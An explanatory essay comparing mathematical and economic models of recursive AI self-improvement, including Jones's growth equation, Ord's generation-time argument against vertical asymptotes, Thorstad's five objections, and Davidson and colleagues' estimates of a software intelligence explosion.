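- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

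With a constant number of researchers, A has an exponent of 1 − β, which is less than 1, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. Human research therefore needs ever more people to keep A growing exponentially.

AI could change this because better software provides more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that A is how efficiently they use computation, and that C is the amount of computation available. When A doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same computers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

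rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the standard growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7, r is 1.2 if β is 0.5 and 0.8 if β is 0.9. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas become steadily harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

Since A measures efficiency here, Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", and says that an actual intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model. Measuring efficiency makes the equation easier to defend, because efficiency has a ratio scale and intelligence may not. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that made them more intelligent.

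That is true only if twice as many copies amount to twice as many researchers. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author assume this by default in a draft paper, *Rebooting the singularity*. In an online discussion of the draft, a commenter objects that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its results twice as good, and that every copy has the same training and the same blind spots. The co-author replies with the example of an imaginary talented researcher called Ava, whose copies could retrain and have new ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to take less and less able ones. The commenter accepts that a few copies of Ava would be as good as new staff, but thinks that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

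Whether growth accelerates could depend on who is right in this dispute. If the effective number of researchers grows only as the square root of C × A, the exponent is 1 + λ/2 − β. For λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, that is 0.85 instead of 1.2. The comparison with Ava also assumes AI systems as flexible as a good human researcher. Existing systems need much more direction, so copying them would probably add less.

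### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the rate of change is A × log A, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every finite time. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another.

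A more important reason is that every turn of the loop takes time. In an equation for continuous growth, each tiny improvement helps with the next one immediately, but a new model can't contribute until someone has designed, trained and started it. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the "generation time".

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year. It reaches infinity after one year. If A² is instead added once a year, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but A is finite every year. If each turn of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit into any finite period, and each can add only a finite amount, so A stays finite.

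Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.
- The gains must add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are short enough for an explosion because they add up to 2. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are too long, however large the gains, because their total grows without limit. The gains don't have to grow, since a constant 10 points per generation is enough when the generation time keeps halving, as in the second example at the start.

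Ord thinks that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short, such as an agent rewriting the software around a language model, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself does not change. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore expects any explosion to go through several phases:

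1. While people do the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each generation doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, A would grow about 4,000-fold a year in the third phase, which would surely count as an explosion. Good's argument therefore works without a vertical asymptote, but A must include what people mean by intelligence, and some measures don't. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite at 100% reliability even if the system is perfectly reliable only at a narrow range of tasks.

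### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against the view that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons to place the burden of proof on those who predict such growth, but he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible.

He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often fails to last. A 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to extend a curve without understanding what drives it. The models of AI research do offer a mechanism, though, in which better AI supplies more researchers.

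His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from who studies it.

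He is probably right about this, but the eighteen-fold fall is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. The industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up the same pace with chips 3 million times as dense. In Jones's model, this means β is only about a fifth of λ, since 3 million to the power of 0.19 is about 18. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose in proportion to the number of transistors, their effort would have grown 3 million-fold instead of eighteen-fold, and progress would have accelerated.

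This calculation doesn't show that an explosion will happen. Chip research also needs factories and laboratories, which extra programs don't provide, and β may rise as transistors approach the size of atoms. But diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if they are strong compared with the growth in research effort, and in this case they were not.

Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and one slow step would be enough to hold up the rest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. For example, when the share of the work that people still do falls from 10% to 1%, the limit on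 the speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. The reply therefore works only if AI systems keep taking over the remaining tasks, including physical work.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that physics and scarce resources set limits. The smallest transistors he describes are about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits matter most for hardware. An AI system can still improve on existing computers by finding better training methods, at least until there are none left to find.

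Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computation brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

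Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as measured by the odds of winning. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence. But Ord's reply doesn't work for weather forecasting, where being able to forecast accurately one more day ahead is a modest improvement by most standards. Thorstad is right that an explosion in computing power need not bring an equal explosion in performance at the tasks people use it for.

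### Weak and strong versions of the thesis

*Rebooting the singularity* responds to criticisms like Thorstad's by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Davidson and his co-author use "singularity" to mean a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Such progress can end long before machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so this definition requires much less than the hypothesis Thorstad argues against. They say the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces less convincing objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

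The claim that a weaker thesis could be nearly as worrying is plausible. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast as it would with people alone. Progress would follow the same curve, with no extra acceleration, but each year would bring a decade's worth. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice and deal with problems.

The standard equation also supports focusing on the weak version, because over a limited range it matters less than the mathematics suggests whether r is above or below 1. Suppose again that the first doubling takes a year. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 6 years if r is 1.2, 10 years if r is 1, and 20 years if r is 0.8. Only the first leads to a vertical asymptote, but all three would change the world within a working lifetime if they lasted that long.

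*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI systems' abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad could accept much of this, because his argument concerns sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. But the weak version does not establish Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. A tenfold speedup that lasted two years would be important, but it might end with machines only somewhat better than people.

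### How strong the feedback is

In the METR note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two economists discuss a paper they wrote with seven others and attribute a lot of confusion to differing definitions of recursive self-improvement. For example, people can easily confuse having a feedback loop with having one strong enough to sustain itself. If r is 0.8, AI systems still help to build better AI systems, but without more computers or people, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time. AI systems already do a large share of the work at some AI companies, which shows that a feedback loop exists but not whether r is above or below 1.

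Researchers have tried to estimate this from the history of software. They often report the ratio of λ to β, which is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is. The draft of *Rebooting the singularity* cites estimates for linear programming, a common type of optimization problem that algorithms have become much better at solving. It gave a 90% interval of 0.082 to 2.42, but a commenter found that the lower end should be 0.82, and the co-author agreed. The co-author prefers a simple estimate of 1.66, while the commenter read the central value in the original source as 1.077. These figures make acceleration more likely than not for this kind of software, but the interval includes values below 1. The figures also describe research by people on one type of algorithm, which may not be a good guide to AI systems improving AI.

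Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine estimates like these with assumptions about automation to forecast what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research. Their forecast depends on how much this speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in a single year at about 60%. Such progress would be remarkable, but this is a much smaller claim than Bostrom's thousandfold increase in 18 months.

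Davidson and colleagues reach a more dramatic result by adding the rest of the economy. In their model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and greater output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. They run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, and it produces a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. Ord's theorem gives a reason not to take the singularity literally, because growth could not reach a vertical asymptote if every round of research had a minimum length, though it could still become very fast.

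Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. It accepts that AI models will become central to developing new models, but argues that friction will increase as companies add computers and agents, because more of the work will be repeated or wasted. In Jones's model, this would mean that λ falls as the number of AI researchers grows, so r could start above 1 and later drop below it. The standard equation can't represent this because it treats r as a constant.

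Ord warns that, because conditions can change, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion. Slow growth may later speed up, and fast growth may slow down. For example, the growth of a laboratory's capabilities would never reach a vertical asymptote if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, even though rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% would naturally suggest one. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, since these show how much faster the loop could still become.

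Present rates of progress are also a poor guide to r because companies keep buying computers and hiring researchers. With r at 0.8, enough extra computation could keep progress steady or speed it up, and progress might look the same as it would with a higher r and less spending. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how fast AI systems would improve if the supply of computers and people stopped growing.
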